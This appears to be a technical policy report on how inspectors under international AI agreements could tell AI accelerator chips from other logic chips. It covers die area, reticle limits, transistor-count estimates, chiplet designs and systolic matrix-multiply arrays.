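# Physical design features that distinguish AI accelerators from other logic chips

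## What counts as an AI accelerator, and what an inspector can see

An AI accelerator is a logic chip built mainly to run the matrix arithmetic of neural networks in data centres. A logic chip computes or switches data rather than only storing it, as a memory chip does. NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) count as AI accelerators, although GPUs were originally made for drawing images. So do the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designed for neural networks from the start. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China since October 2022. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements under which states would count accelerators, cap their production or keep them in monitored buildings.

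Any scheme of this kind requires an inspector to examine a wafer, a piece cut from one, or a finished component and decide whether it is an AI accelerator. Wafers are thin discs of silicon that carry many copies of a chip design, and the same machines can produce wafers of AI accelerators, phone processors, server processors or network switches. The maker may have a reason to lie, so the evidence has to come from the object itself. Five physical features could help identify an accelerator: the area of the chip, its grids of multiplying circuits, the memory on the chip itself, its connection to fast external memory, and its links to other chips.

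### How a chip comes into being

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Engineers specify what the chip should do, and software turns their description into design files that define the circuit's physical layout. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. The designer then sends the files to a fabrication plant, or fab. Most designers don't own a fab, so they use a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips in accelerators.

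The fab turns the files into photomasks, plates that work like stencils. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto a wafer, usually 300 mm across, and the fab etches the pattern that the light leaves. The fab repeats this through hundreds of steps, forming the transistors first and then adding layers of metal wiring over them. An inspector looking at a finished wafer therefore sees the top of the wiring, which covers the transistors. The lithography machine prints one rectangle at a time, and on standard machines the largest is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Engineers call this maximum the reticle limit. About sixty rectangles of that size fit on a wafer.

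Wafers then usually go to a different plant, where a packaging firm cuts them into dies, which are rectangular pieces of patterned silicon. The firm tests the dies and assembles the good ones into packages. A package is the finished component and may hold several dies. A die designed to work with others in one package is called a chiplet. NVIDIA's H100, the accelerator that several treaty proposals use as their unit of measurement, has one large logic die with six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Each stack consists of memory dies piled on top of one another, and thousands of wires connect the stacks to the logic die. Server makers mount the packages on circuit boards and the boards in racks.

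### Why neural networks need four things at once

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in matrices. To process text, a computer converts it to numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a matrix of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. A network with 100 billion weights has the equivalent of a thousand such matrices and uses all of them to produce each fragment of a word, which takes about 200 billion operations. To do this much arithmetic, designers use matrix-multiply arrays, which are dense grids of multiply-and-add circuits.

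The arrays take in new numbers every clock cycle, and their circuits sit idle if the numbers arrive late. A chip uses the same number in many multiplications. When it multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, for example, it uses each entry 1,000 times. It therefore helps to keep these numbers nearby in SRAM, which is fast memory made of transistors on the logic die itself.

SRAM takes up too much silicon to hold a whole network, though. 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, hundreds of times more than the SRAM on a die can hold. The weights have to sit in external memory, and the chip has to read all of them to write one word fragment for one user. A memory connection that carries five terabytes per second takes 40 milliseconds to deliver them, which caps the output at 25 fragments per second however fast the arrays are. Operators raise total output by serving many users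 from the same read, but they still want the fastest memory they can get, which in data centres is usually HBM.

Finally, the largest networks do not fit in one package, and training one within months takes thousands of packages working together. The packages constantly exchange partial results through circuits called SerDes, which send data off the chip at high speed over a few wires.

A chip that lacks one of these four things can still run a neural network, but it does so badly because the silicon used for the other three sits partly idle. Fitting all four onto one piece of silicon takes room, so die area is also a sign. But each of the four is ordinary on its own. Server processors carry a lot of SRAM, network switches consist largely of SerDes, and many phone processors contain a small matrix-multiply array for photographs and speech. Such chips are lookalikes, meaning they show a sign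 of an AI accelerator but serve another purpose.

### Whether the difference is easy to see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) makes the most confident claim that AI chips can be distinguished from other chips. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China track every new AI chip from the fab onwards, with little expected disruption to the rest of the industry. According to the paper, phone chips and other products of the same manufacturing processes are "easily differentiated" from AI chips because current AI chips have a large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components. The paper adds that this describes chips at the time of writing and that designs would change.

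Elsewhere, the document is less definite. Its notes on definitions concede that no "bright line" separates AI chips from the rest. As a precedent, it cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors waited at factory gates and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Chips are harder to inspect, according to the document, because their outward characteristics reveal little about their function or performance. A parallel version of the proposed AI treaty appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article II* covers circuits designed primarily for AI and names GPUs, TPUs and NPUs as examples. It also covers hardware that owners could repurpose, and leaves the precise definition to a future annex. NPUs, or neural processing units, often occupy only a small part of a phone or laptop chip. Coverage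 therefore depends heavily on the word "primarily", which describes the designer's purpose, and an inspector cannot see that purpose with a microscope.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, was more pessimistic. In January 2025 it reviewed how well foundries could tell whether a customer's chip exceeded the American performance limits. It concluded that customers might misrepresent their chips in ways a foundry would struggle to catch, and said it had seen persistent efforts at evasion. Contracts could forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even a foundry that analysed it could find the chip's performance hard to assess.

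A chip's arithmetic speed is hard to work out from the layout file, even though the file contains the whole circuit. The speed depends on the number of multipliers and how often they run. The layout fixes the number, but an inspector would have to find the multipliers among tens of billions of transistors. The clock rate also depends on voltage and cooling, which the customer chooses later. The number of working multipliers in the finished product can also differ from the number in the layout, because makers routinely switch off part of a die to get round defects and a package may combine two or more dies. The Bureau preferred measures that a foundry and a packaging firm can check between them, such as the generation of the manufacturing process and the transistor count. It paired these with a presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled unless a trusted party vouches for them.

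These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Bureau was asking whether a given die exceeds a numerical threshold, in some cases by a narrow margin and after the customer had designed the chip around the rule. Scher and colleagues were comparing today's typical accelerator with today's typical phone chip. An inspector under an agreement would start with that easier comparison, but would face a problem closer to the Bureau's once chipmakers had adapted to the agreement.

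Researchers on verification (checking compliance with agreements) have mostly set the problem aside. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked out in some detail how inspectors could account for chips at fabs and data centres, but called the choice of which chips to monitor "an open question". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used the American export criteria for simplicity, noted that the United States had already had to revise them, and left a fuller analysis to others. In arguing that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building, they also wrote that AI chips are "not particularly physically distinct". This seems to contradict the claim of easy differentiation, which shares an author with their paper, but that claim was made in a different context.

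The studies of 2025 and 2026 largely take the category of AI accelerator as given. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set their scope at thousands of "high-end AI chips" and avoid tying the threshold to any current product, reasoning that today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say that an agreement must specify which chip types to track. They exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors and cover only AI accelerators, without distinguishing between types. They judge that tracking every accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation would be technically sufficient to keep new chips under control.

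That judgement holds only if somebody at the fab knows which wafers to track. In data centres, Scher and colleagues get around the lack of a clear line between AI chips and other chips by measuring capacity. Under their rule, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s is monitored if its chips could train or run AI, however they are labelled. They count an H100 as performing 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This test doesn't work at the fab, where the wafers have not yet been cut, packaged or powered, so an inspector there has to examine the silicon itself.

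### What each inspection point shows

An inspector can check for the five signs at several points between the design file and the server. Different signs are visible at different points and require different equipment, and each inspection reveals some of the maker's confidential information.

| Inspection point | Signs in view | Equipment | Confidential information exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design file or masks | Die area, matrix-multiply arrays, SRAM, and the on-die circuits for external memory and for links | Layout software for the file; a mask-inspection microscope for the masks | The complete circuit layout; with the masks, also details of the fab's process |
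| Wafer | Die area at once; contact patterns that hint at memory and link circuits; arrays and SRAM only beneath the wiring | Ruler and optical microscope; infrared microscope through the back of the silicon for large blocks; electron microscope and layer removal on a sacrificed die | From the surface, die size and production volume; from below it, the designer's layout and the fab's process |
| Bare die | The same signs as on the wafer | The same, on a piece that fits in a laboratory | The same, plus the share of dies that pass testing |
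| Package | Number and size of the dies; HBM stacks; arrays and SRAM only by destroying the package; actual speed when powered | Calipers, X-ray machine, test bench | Packaging method, memory supplier, measured performance |
| Circuit board | Number of packages and the links between them; HBM once the cooler comes off | Camera, hand tools, test bench | Serial numbers, buyer, server and network design; on a working machine, possibly the user's data |

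The wafer row matters most for an agreement that starts at the fab, but an inspector can't use HBM to identify an accelerator at that stage. Wafers leave the fab without memory stacks, which are made in other factories (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers) and joined to the logic die at the packaging plant. The links between packages don't exist yet either. An inspector can look for the logic die's half of each connection, which is already on the wafer. This includes the circuits that will connect to the memory and the SerDes that will connect to other chips. These are much less conspicuous than a ring of memory stacks, and they show what a maker could attach, which may differ from what it will attach.

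The Bureau of Industry and Security described how a customer might use this gap. The customer orders dies with a transistor count just under the warning level, then 50 billion in combination with HBM, and hires a separate packaging firm to build them into a component that exceeds the limits. The foundry sees only the individual dies. Scher and colleagues would close the gap by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly together, so that an inspector could follow a suspect wafer to where it is packaged, as long as the owner sends it to the declared destination.

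Looking beneath the wiring is slow and destructive. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers in a leading chip. The destructive method is to photograph a layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, and they are unsure whether even this would reveal the full design. They also expect foundries, designers and their governments to resist anything that exposes trade secrets. But they want proof that a chip contains no hidden circuit that would defeat monitoring, and such a circuit could be tiny. Telling an accelerator from a phone processor is easier, and a blurred image might be enough, because the blocks an inspector needs to recognise take up a good part of the die.

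*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections to confirm that a plant makes only authorised designs. Inspectors would check whether a chip matches an approved design, rather than whether it is an AI accelerator. A rough match of size and block positions is feasible, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues list exact matching of a scanned layout to the designer's own description of the circuit as an unsolved research problem.

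Because the more detailed examinations destroy the chip, inspectors would have to work from samples, as Baker suggests for chips at data centres and storage sites. The more widespread the cheating, the fewer samples they need. If one wafer in twenty carries undeclared accelerators, 59 wafers picked at random give a 95% chance of including at least one; if one in a hundred does, it takes 299. The inspector must still recognise the accelerator, however. Every die of a design comes from the same masks, so a disguise that fools the inspector once will fool the inspector on all 299 wafers. Extra samples therefore help against a maker who hides accelerators among other wafers, but not against one who has changed what an accelerator looks like.

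The package and the board show an inspector the most for the least effort. The inspector can see the HBM and, with the maker's software, time a working chip. However, IAPS notes that most versions of the H100 ship with five of their six memory stacks enabled, so a count of stacks overstates the usable memory. Labels do not prove that a server is genuine, either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set out non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already smuggled to China. The paper recommends that inspectors test whether equipment runs and check the stickers for tampering. Inspectors at this stage also see only what someone has chosen to present, whereas a fab has a limited number of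 exits to monitor.

### Two errors and two tests

An inspector can miss an AI accelerator or wrongly flag a chip that resembles one. A miss at the fab recurs with every wafer of that design, perhaps for years, and nothing prompts a second look. A false flag is easier to correct, since the inspector can ask for the design file or follow the wafer to packaging, but it delays an innocent company's shipment and exposes its secrets. If false flags happen often, fabs and their governments will stop cooperating.

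How often it happens depends on the number of other chips that share the sign, and this is the first test for each of the five. The effect is larger than one might guess, because most designs at a fab are not accelerators. Suppose a fab makes 1,000 designs, of which 100 are AI accelerators, and suppose a sign appears on 95% of the accelerators and on 10% of everything else. The inspector flags 95 accelerators and 90 lookalikes, so nearly half the flags are wrong. If only 1% of the other chips share the sign, the wrong flags fall to nine. (The figures are invented, and a real count should go by wafers as well as designs, since one popular phone processor can occupy more wafers than dozens of rarer chips.)

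Sharing measures how well a sign works when nobody is trying to hide it. Once an agreement is in force, makers can respond by hiding or omitting the sign, so the other test is the disguise loss, the share of AI computing per wafer that they lose by doing so. If an open design yields 100 units of AI computing per wafer and the best version without the sign yields 60, the disguise loss is 40%. A maker facing a loss of *c* needs 1/(1 − *c*) times as many wafers for the same computing. At 10% that is 1.1 times as many, a small burden for a determined state. At 50% it is twice as many, and at 90% ten times.

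Wafers are the right thing to count because advanced fabs are few, expensive and hard to hide, which limits how many wafers a violator can get. Suppose a state can divert 10,000 wafers a year from phone chips without anyone noticing. If disguising its AI chips sacrifices 50% of the AI computing per wafer, the state gets as much as it would from 5,000 undisguised wafers. If the loss is 90%, it gets the equivalent of 1,000. Whether either amount is tolerable depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. This measure leaves out other burdens, such as a design effort of a year or more, rewritten software and higher electricity bills. Those burdens matter much less to a government that has decided to cheat than to a company that has to make a profit.

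A sign can pass one test and fail the other. If almost no other chip shares a sign but designers can easily leave it off, it may catch only makers who are not hiding anything. Other signs are very hard for an accelerator to do without, but may be so common that they flag many other chips too. The results also go out of date. For instance, how much an accelerator loses without fast external memory depends on how large networks are and how operators run them, so a change in either could make it much easier to leave that memory off, even if the chips stayed the same.

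## Measuring die area and estimating the transistor count

Die area is the first feature an inspector can check on a finished wafer, and measuring it takes only a ruler. The dies are identical rectangles in rows and columns, separated by narrow strips, called scribe lines or streets, where a saw will later cut. *Test structure placement on a semiconductor wafer*, a TSMC patent (Chen, Chuang and colleagues, 2016), defines the width of a scribe line as the distance between neighbouring dies. The repeat distance, measured from any point on one die to the same point on the next, is therefore the width of the die plus the width of one scribe line. Multiplying the repeat distances in the two directions gives the area of the die plus a thin border.

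Including the streets, the strips between dies where the wafer is cut, causes a larger percentage error in the area of a small die than a large one. A wafer map in the University of Pennsylvania's *ASDBLR02 array* (2002) shows dies of 3.72 by 3.43 mm that repeat every 3.84 by 3.71 mm, so counting the streets as part of the die would overstate its area by 12%. Streets of the same width would add only about 1% to a die of 814 mm², the size of NVIDIA's H100. Measuring across several dies at once also reduces the reading error per die. An error of half a millimetre across eight dies is about 0.06 mm per die, which changes the area of a 26 by 31 mm die by less than half a percent.

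The repeat distance is harder for a maker to misstate than a wafer's label or a chip's clock rate, because cutting the wafer at a false spacing would ruin the dies. The distance comes from the masks, so it is the same on every wafer of a design, and the factory's machines depend on it. The saw has to follow the streets, and the machine that lifts the cut dies has to travel the right distance to reach the next one. USPTO.report's *Method and apparatus for aligning the position of die on a wafer* describes such a machine, which moves by the average street width plus the nominal size of the die.

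The inspector has to avoid mistaking an exposure for a single die. When dies are small, the lithography machine prints several in each exposure. The Pennsylvania wafer has twelve dies per exposure, and the exposures repeat every 11.52 by 14.84 mm. Streets run between all twelve dies, so measuring from one street to the next gives the size of a single die.

### Why accelerators are about as large as a die can be

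The size of the mask, also called the reticle, and the reduction of the optics determine the reticle limit. *Anamorphic High NA Optics enabling EUV Lithography with sub 8nm Resolution* (Heil, Kneer and colleagues, 2015) gives the dimensions for standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips. The pattern on the mask measures 104 by 132 mm, and the optics shrink each side to a quarter of its length, so the pattern covers 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², on the wafer.

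Accelerator designers have good reasons to use most of that area. Circuits on the same die can exchange data over short, thin wires, while sending data off the die takes extra driver circuits and more energy. A larger die holds more matrix-multiply arrays and more SRAM to feed them, so more data can stay on the die. It also has longer edges, where the connections to HBM go.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs grew until they reached the limit on die size. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 551 mm² for the K40, 610 mm² for the P100, 815 mm² for the V100, 826 mm² for the A100 and 814 mm² for the H100. Readly (2024) treats anything above 800 mm² as effectively at the limit. For the next generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA joined two large dies in one package, with 208 billion transistors in total, and it kept the two-die arrangement for Blackwell's successor, Rubin.

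### Machines that print half the area, and chips that fill a wafer

A newer type of EUV machine has a smaller limit. Its optics have a higher numerical aperture (NA), meaning they take in a wider cone of light, which lets them print finer detail. The smallest printable feature is *k* × wavelength / NA, where *k* depends on the process. With *k* at 0.3 and a wavelength of 13.5 nm, the smallest feature is 12.3 nm at the standard NA of 0.33 and 7.4 nm at the new NA of 0.55.

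The problem occurs at the mask, which in EUV is a mirror. Light strikes it at an angle of 6° and reflects to the other side, and the incoming and outgoing cones must not overlap. The aperture at the mask equals the aperture at the wafer divided by the reduction. For a standard machine that is 0.33/4, or 0.0825, so each cone extends 4.7° either side of its centre. For the new machine it would be 0.55/4, so each cone would extend 7.9° either side and the two would overlap.

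Heil and colleagues considered several ways to keep the cones from colliding. A steeper angle of 9° makes the raised pattern on the mask cast shadows that spoil the image. An eightfold reduction in both directions narrows the cones but cuts the field to a quarter and slows production. They therefore proposed an eightfold reduction only in the direction in which the cones collide. The field becomes 104/4 by 132/8 mm, or 26 by 16.5 mm, which is 429 mm². A larger mask would have avoided the loss. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, the original plan included a 9-inch mask, but mask makers could not handle it. Cadence says about 90% of designs fit into the half field. The largest accelerators are too big for it.

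The machine can still produce an 800 mm² die by printing its two halves in separate exposures and joining them, which is called stitching. *Design Enablement of Low-Cost Stitching in High-NA EUV Patterning*, by Jain, Gupta and Wöltgens, tested a simple method that leaves a strip one micrometre wide empty on the high-NA layers and runs the connections over it in higher wiring layers, which full-field machines print. In two small circuits, this lowered the maximum clock rate by 2–3% and raised power use by 1–3%. The strip took up 0.2–0.4% of the area because the circuits were only about a quarter and half a millimetre across. On a die 30 mm tall, it would take up a few thousandths of a percent. The speed penalty on a full-size accelerator is less certain, since it depends on which connections cross the seam. Designers can also run the fine lines themselves across the seam. *High NA EUV stitching*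 (2024) reports that several groups have demonstrated this, although it requires better masks.

So far, the smaller field has hardly affected accelerators. In a joint announcement with Intel, ASML (2026), the Dutch company that builds the machines, said that Intel uses high NA on selected layers of some Core Ultra processors for personal computers. Intel's customers can either fit their designs to the existing mask or stitch. In another announcement, with TSMC, ASML (2026) said that TSMC intends to use high NA in volume production from 2030, and that the two companies want 12-inch masks ready for production by 2033. Braun explains in *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* that these masks would again allow dies of about 800 mm² without stitching. Until those masks are available, some accelerator designers may prefer dies under 429 mm² to avoid the seam. An inspector who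 looked only for dies near the old limit would then miss these chips, even though their makers weren't trying to hide them.

Cerebras, an American chip designer, joins far more than two fields. Its WSE-3, announced in 2024, is a single square of silicon 215 mm on each side. Its area of 46,225 mm² is 54 times the reticle limit and takes up most of a wafer. TSMC prints the same block 84 times in a grid, lays wires across the streets between the blocks, and leaves the blocks joined. The repeat distance gives about 550 mm² for each block, so someone who measured only that distance would take each block for a large but ordinary die. Under a microscope, the wires crossing the streets distinguish this wafer from an ordinary one, where the saw would sever them.

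### From area to a transistor count

Newer processes fit more transistors into the same area, so an inspector can't compare dies from different processes by size alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrects for this by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It calls the result the approximated transistor count, and its rule for foundries uses 30 billion as the first threshold.

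The H100 shows how far off an estimated transistor count can be. NVIDIA (2022) lists the die at 814 mm² with 80 billion transistors, or 98.3 million transistors per square millimetre, the figure in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. TSMC makes the chip on a customised version of its 5 nm process. An inspector without NVIDIA's total would need a density for that process, but published densities differ widely, and Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives three.

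| Density used (million transistors per mm²) | Estimate for the H100 | Compared with NVIDIA's 80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 171, the figure that circulated for years | 139 billion | 74% too high |
| 137.6, for the process's densest logic cells | 112 billion | 40% too high |
| 92.3, for its larger and faster cells | 75 billion | 6% too low |

The figure of 171 came from multiplying the density of TSMC's previous process by TSMC's claimed improvement. Angstronomics instead measured electron-microscope images of an Apple phone processor. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits arranged in rows. In this chip, the rows were 210 nm high and the transistor gates were 51 nm apart. A common industry formula then estimates density from a mix of two cells: a simple gate with 4 transistors that is 3 gate spacings wide, weighted at 60%, and a storage cell with 32 transistors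 that is 19 spacings wide, weighted at 40%.

0.6 × 4/(3 × 51 × 210) + 0.4 × 32/(19 × 51 × 210) = 0.0001376 transistors per nm²

This equals 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the 138.2 million that WikiChip lists. The 137.6 million figure also fits phone processors well. For Apple's A14, which has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm², it gives an estimate of 12.1 billion, an error of 3%. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* had earlier reported that the A14 fell well short of the density TSMC claimed, and attributed the gap to SRAM, which was no longer shrinking as fast as logic. Angstronomics' explanation, that the assumed density was wrong from the start, is better supported because it is based on the transistors' dimensions.

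The H100 is much less dense than the A14 even though the process is nearly the same, probably in part because designers who want speed use larger cells that carry more current. Angstronomics' figure for such cells comes close to the H100's average, which Angstronomics calls a coincidence. A real die also contains SRAM and SerDes, which the formula leaves out. An inspector can therefore expect the dense-cell figure to be about right for a phone processor and much too high for an accelerator. This overestimate at least leads to false flags rather than misses.

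For dies made on the same process, an estimated transistor count adds no information beyond die area, because multiplying every area by the same density leaves the order unchanged. The estimate helps only when an agreement sets one transistor threshold for several processes, and as density rises, that threshold soon covers small dies. The Lifeboat Foundation (2025) cites estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2 nm process, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF3. A die reaches 30 billion transistors at 218 mm² if the density is 137.6 million per square millimetre, but at 96 mm², hardly larger than the A14, if the density is 313 million.

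People can also disagree about which transistors to count. Many transistors on a die never compute anything. Angstronomics explains that on TSMC's 5 nm process, a dummy gate separates each cell from its neighbour. Designers also commonly fill empty areas with unused structures so that the fab's etching and polishing work evenly. Another question is whether to include parts that the maker has switched off. The full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, and the two versions NVIDIA announced use 132 and 114 of them, but the count of 80 billion transistors is for the full die.

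A maker just above a threshold would want to leave all of these out of the count. The inspector could not check the maker's claim without tracing the wiring, since a dummy looks much like a working transistor apart from its connections. The Bureau's formula avoids this problem by counting the transistors the process could fit into the area, whatever the designer put there. But the maker of a chip like the H100 could then truthfully object that more than a quarter of the estimated 112 billion transistors do not exist. An agreement that used the formula would have to fix the density of each process in advance, and states would have an incentive to argue about it. On the 5 nm process, raising the density from 137.6 million to 171 million transistors per mm² lowers the die area that reaches the 30-billion threshold from 218 mm² to 175 mm².

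### Other large dies, and accelerators made of small ones

Few of the dies made at a fab are large, and not all of those are accelerators. The GPU in NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, measures about 750 mm², 8% less than the H100. NVIDIA also puts that die on server cards, so the same wafer can supply both markets. Intel's Emerald Rapids server processors combine two dies of roughly 760 mm² each, and IBM's Power10 processor die measures 602 mm². The largest network switch chips and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase) also reach several hundred square millimetres. Size therefore rules out most phone chips and other small products, but an inspector who selects every die above 600 mm² will also flag chips for gaming and ordinary servers.

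The more serious problem is that some accelerators have no large compute die. AMD's MI300X has eight compute chiplets of about 115 mm² each on four base dies of about 370 mm² each. The compute chiplets contain the matrix-multiply arrays and are only about a third larger than an Apple A14. AMD did not choose this design to evade inspection, and the MI300X competes openly with NVIDIA's GPUs, which suggests that using small compute dies puts a maker at little disadvantage.

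### What a maker loses by splitting a die

Every wafer has defects, such as specks of dust that break a wire. If they fall at random, the share of dies without a defect is exp(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the average number of defects per unit area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 800 mm² has an average of 0.8 defects, and 45% of such dies are flawless. A die of 200 mm² has an average of 0.2 defects, and 82% are flawless. The same amount of silicon yields 1.82 times as much good area when the maker produces four 200 mm² dies in place of each 800 mm² die.

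This advantage depends on testing the small dies before assembly. If the maker joined four untested dies, all four would be good in only 0.82⁴ of cases, which is 45% again. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test* describes how makers test bare dies, memory stacks and finished packages. They have a strong incentive to find faults early because HBM can account for half the cost of a package.

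Small dies also waste less area at the wafer's round edge. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies of area *A* on a wafer of diameter *d* is π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*). A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm² or 306 dies of 200 mm², which is enough for 76 four-die packages.

Against these gains stands the cost of the links between the dies. The following deductions are rough assumptions:

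- Link circuits take up 10% of each small die.
- The links carry 10 terabytes per second, the speed NVIDIA gives for the connection between Blackwell's two dies, at half a picojoule per bit. That comes to 40 watts, or 4% of a package that draws 1,000 watts, and the arithmetic slows by the same share.
- The more complicated assembly ruins another 5% of packages.

Together these leave 82% of the computing that the good small dies would otherwise provide.

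The yield formula also underestimates the large die's yield, because NVIDIA can switch off a defective processor block in the H100 and use the rest of the die. If 70% of the area tolerates defects, only the other 30% counts in the formula. The share of usable dies then rises to 79% for the large die and 94% for the small one. The table compares the two designs per wafer, counting AI computing in units of one large die and assuming that both designs switch off the same share of their blocks.

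| | One 800 mm² die | Four 200 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Room on the wafer | 64 | 76 |
| Good packages, if any defect ruins a die | 29 | 63 |
| The same, after the cost of links and assembly | 29 | 51 |
| Good packages, if 70% of the area tolerates defects | 50 | 72 |
| The same, after the cost of links and assembly | 50 | 59 |

Splitting comes out ahead in both cases, by about three-quarters in the first and nearly a fifth in the second. The second is closer to how accelerator makers work. There, the maker would lose by splitting only if links and assembly consumed more than 30% of the computing, rather than the 18% assumed here. That could happen with poor packaging or with software that moves a lot of data between the dies. It could also happen if the maker kept dividing, because link circuits sit along the edge of a die. Each time the maker quarters a die, the edge length per unit of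 area doubles, and so does the share of silicon that the links take up.

The result also depends on the defect density, which is high when a process is new. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* reported an average yield of 80% on a test chip and a much lower yield for a die the size of a phone processor. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the simple formula predicts 3.3 times as much good silicon from four small dies as from one large die. A state with less mature fabs would have an ordinary commercial reason to build accelerators from small dies, so the inspector could not treat that choice as evidence of cheating.

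The disguise loss for die area is therefore close to zero, and negative on these assumptions. The maker needs a packaging plant that can connect dies with high-speed links and a design that spreads the work among them, but it does not need more wafers.

Adding up all the dies in a package recovers most of the information lost when a chip is split into smaller dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security sums the approximated transistor counts of all the dies in a package, so four dies of 200 mm² count the same as one of 800 mm². The MI300X's compute chiplets look unremarkable on the wafer, but its package contains about 2,400 mm² of logic silicon, nearly three times as much as an H100. However, the inspector can make this count only at the packaging plant, and a large total is not enough to identify an accelerator. AMD's EPYC server processors, which are built mainly for ordinary server work,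 contain up to sixteen processor dies of about 70 mm² each, or more than 1,100 mm² excluding the die that connects them.

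## Finding the matrix-multiply arrays

An AMD EPYC processor can contain more logic silicon than an H100, but it does far less matrix arithmetic. Its chiplets consist mostly of general-purpose cores and their SRAM. The H100 has hundreds of small circuits that only multiply and add, which do nearly all the arithmetic when it runs a neural network. An inspector would learn more about a chip's purpose by counting these circuits than by measuring the die, though counting them is harder.

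### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

To multiply two matrices, a chip pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. The basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, and the circuit that performs it a MAC unit.

A systolic array is a grid of identical multiply-accumulate (MAC) units that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. Gorodecky (2026), in *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout*, uses a two-by-two grid for 8-bit integers, which is small enough for a reader to follow the method by hand.

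Suppose the inputs are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The array first loads one weight into each unit. The inputs then enter from the left. The first number of each input row goes to the top units, and the second goes to the bottom units one tick later. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and adds the total from the unit above. It passes the new total down and the input to the right.

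| Tick | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 2 × 7 + 5 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 4 × 7 + 15 = 43 | 2 × 8 + 6 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 4 × 8 + 18 = 50 |

The totals that leave the bottom row form the product, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The eight multiplications need sixteen operands, but the array reads only eight numbers from memory because it uses each one twice. In a grid of 256 by 256 units, each input passes through 256 units, so one read supplies 256 multiplications.

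This saves a lot of energy. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google chose a systolic design because reading a large SRAM takes much more power than arithmetic. For illustration, if reading a number took ten times as much energy as one multiply-accumulate, a lone MAC unit that read a new input for every step would use 11 times the energy of the arithmetic itself. A 4-by-4 grid would use 1 + 10/4, or 3.5 times, a 16-by-16 grid about 1.6 times, and a 256-by-256 grid about 1.04 times. These figures ignore the energy for reading weights, which stay in place for many steps.

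The array also saves wiring, because each unit connects only to its neighbours and only the units at the edge need a path to memory. If all 65,536 units in the large grid fetched two 8-bit numbers from memory at every tick, they would need more than a million wires.

*AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) compares a systolic array with a GPU and a mesh of small processors, and finds that the systolic array packs MAC units most densely. It also warns that the square shape makes such arrays hard to scale, partly because small matrices leave part of a large square empty. A 100-by-100 weight matrix fills only 15% of a 256-by-256 array.

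### From one large array to hundreds of small ones

Google's first TPU, which it began using in its data centres in 2015, has a single array of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units. The 65,536 units run at 700 million cycles per second and together perform 92 trillion operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the array takes up about a quarter of the die, the main SRAM buffer almost a third, and the control circuits only 2%. Control circuits take up far more of an ordinary processor.

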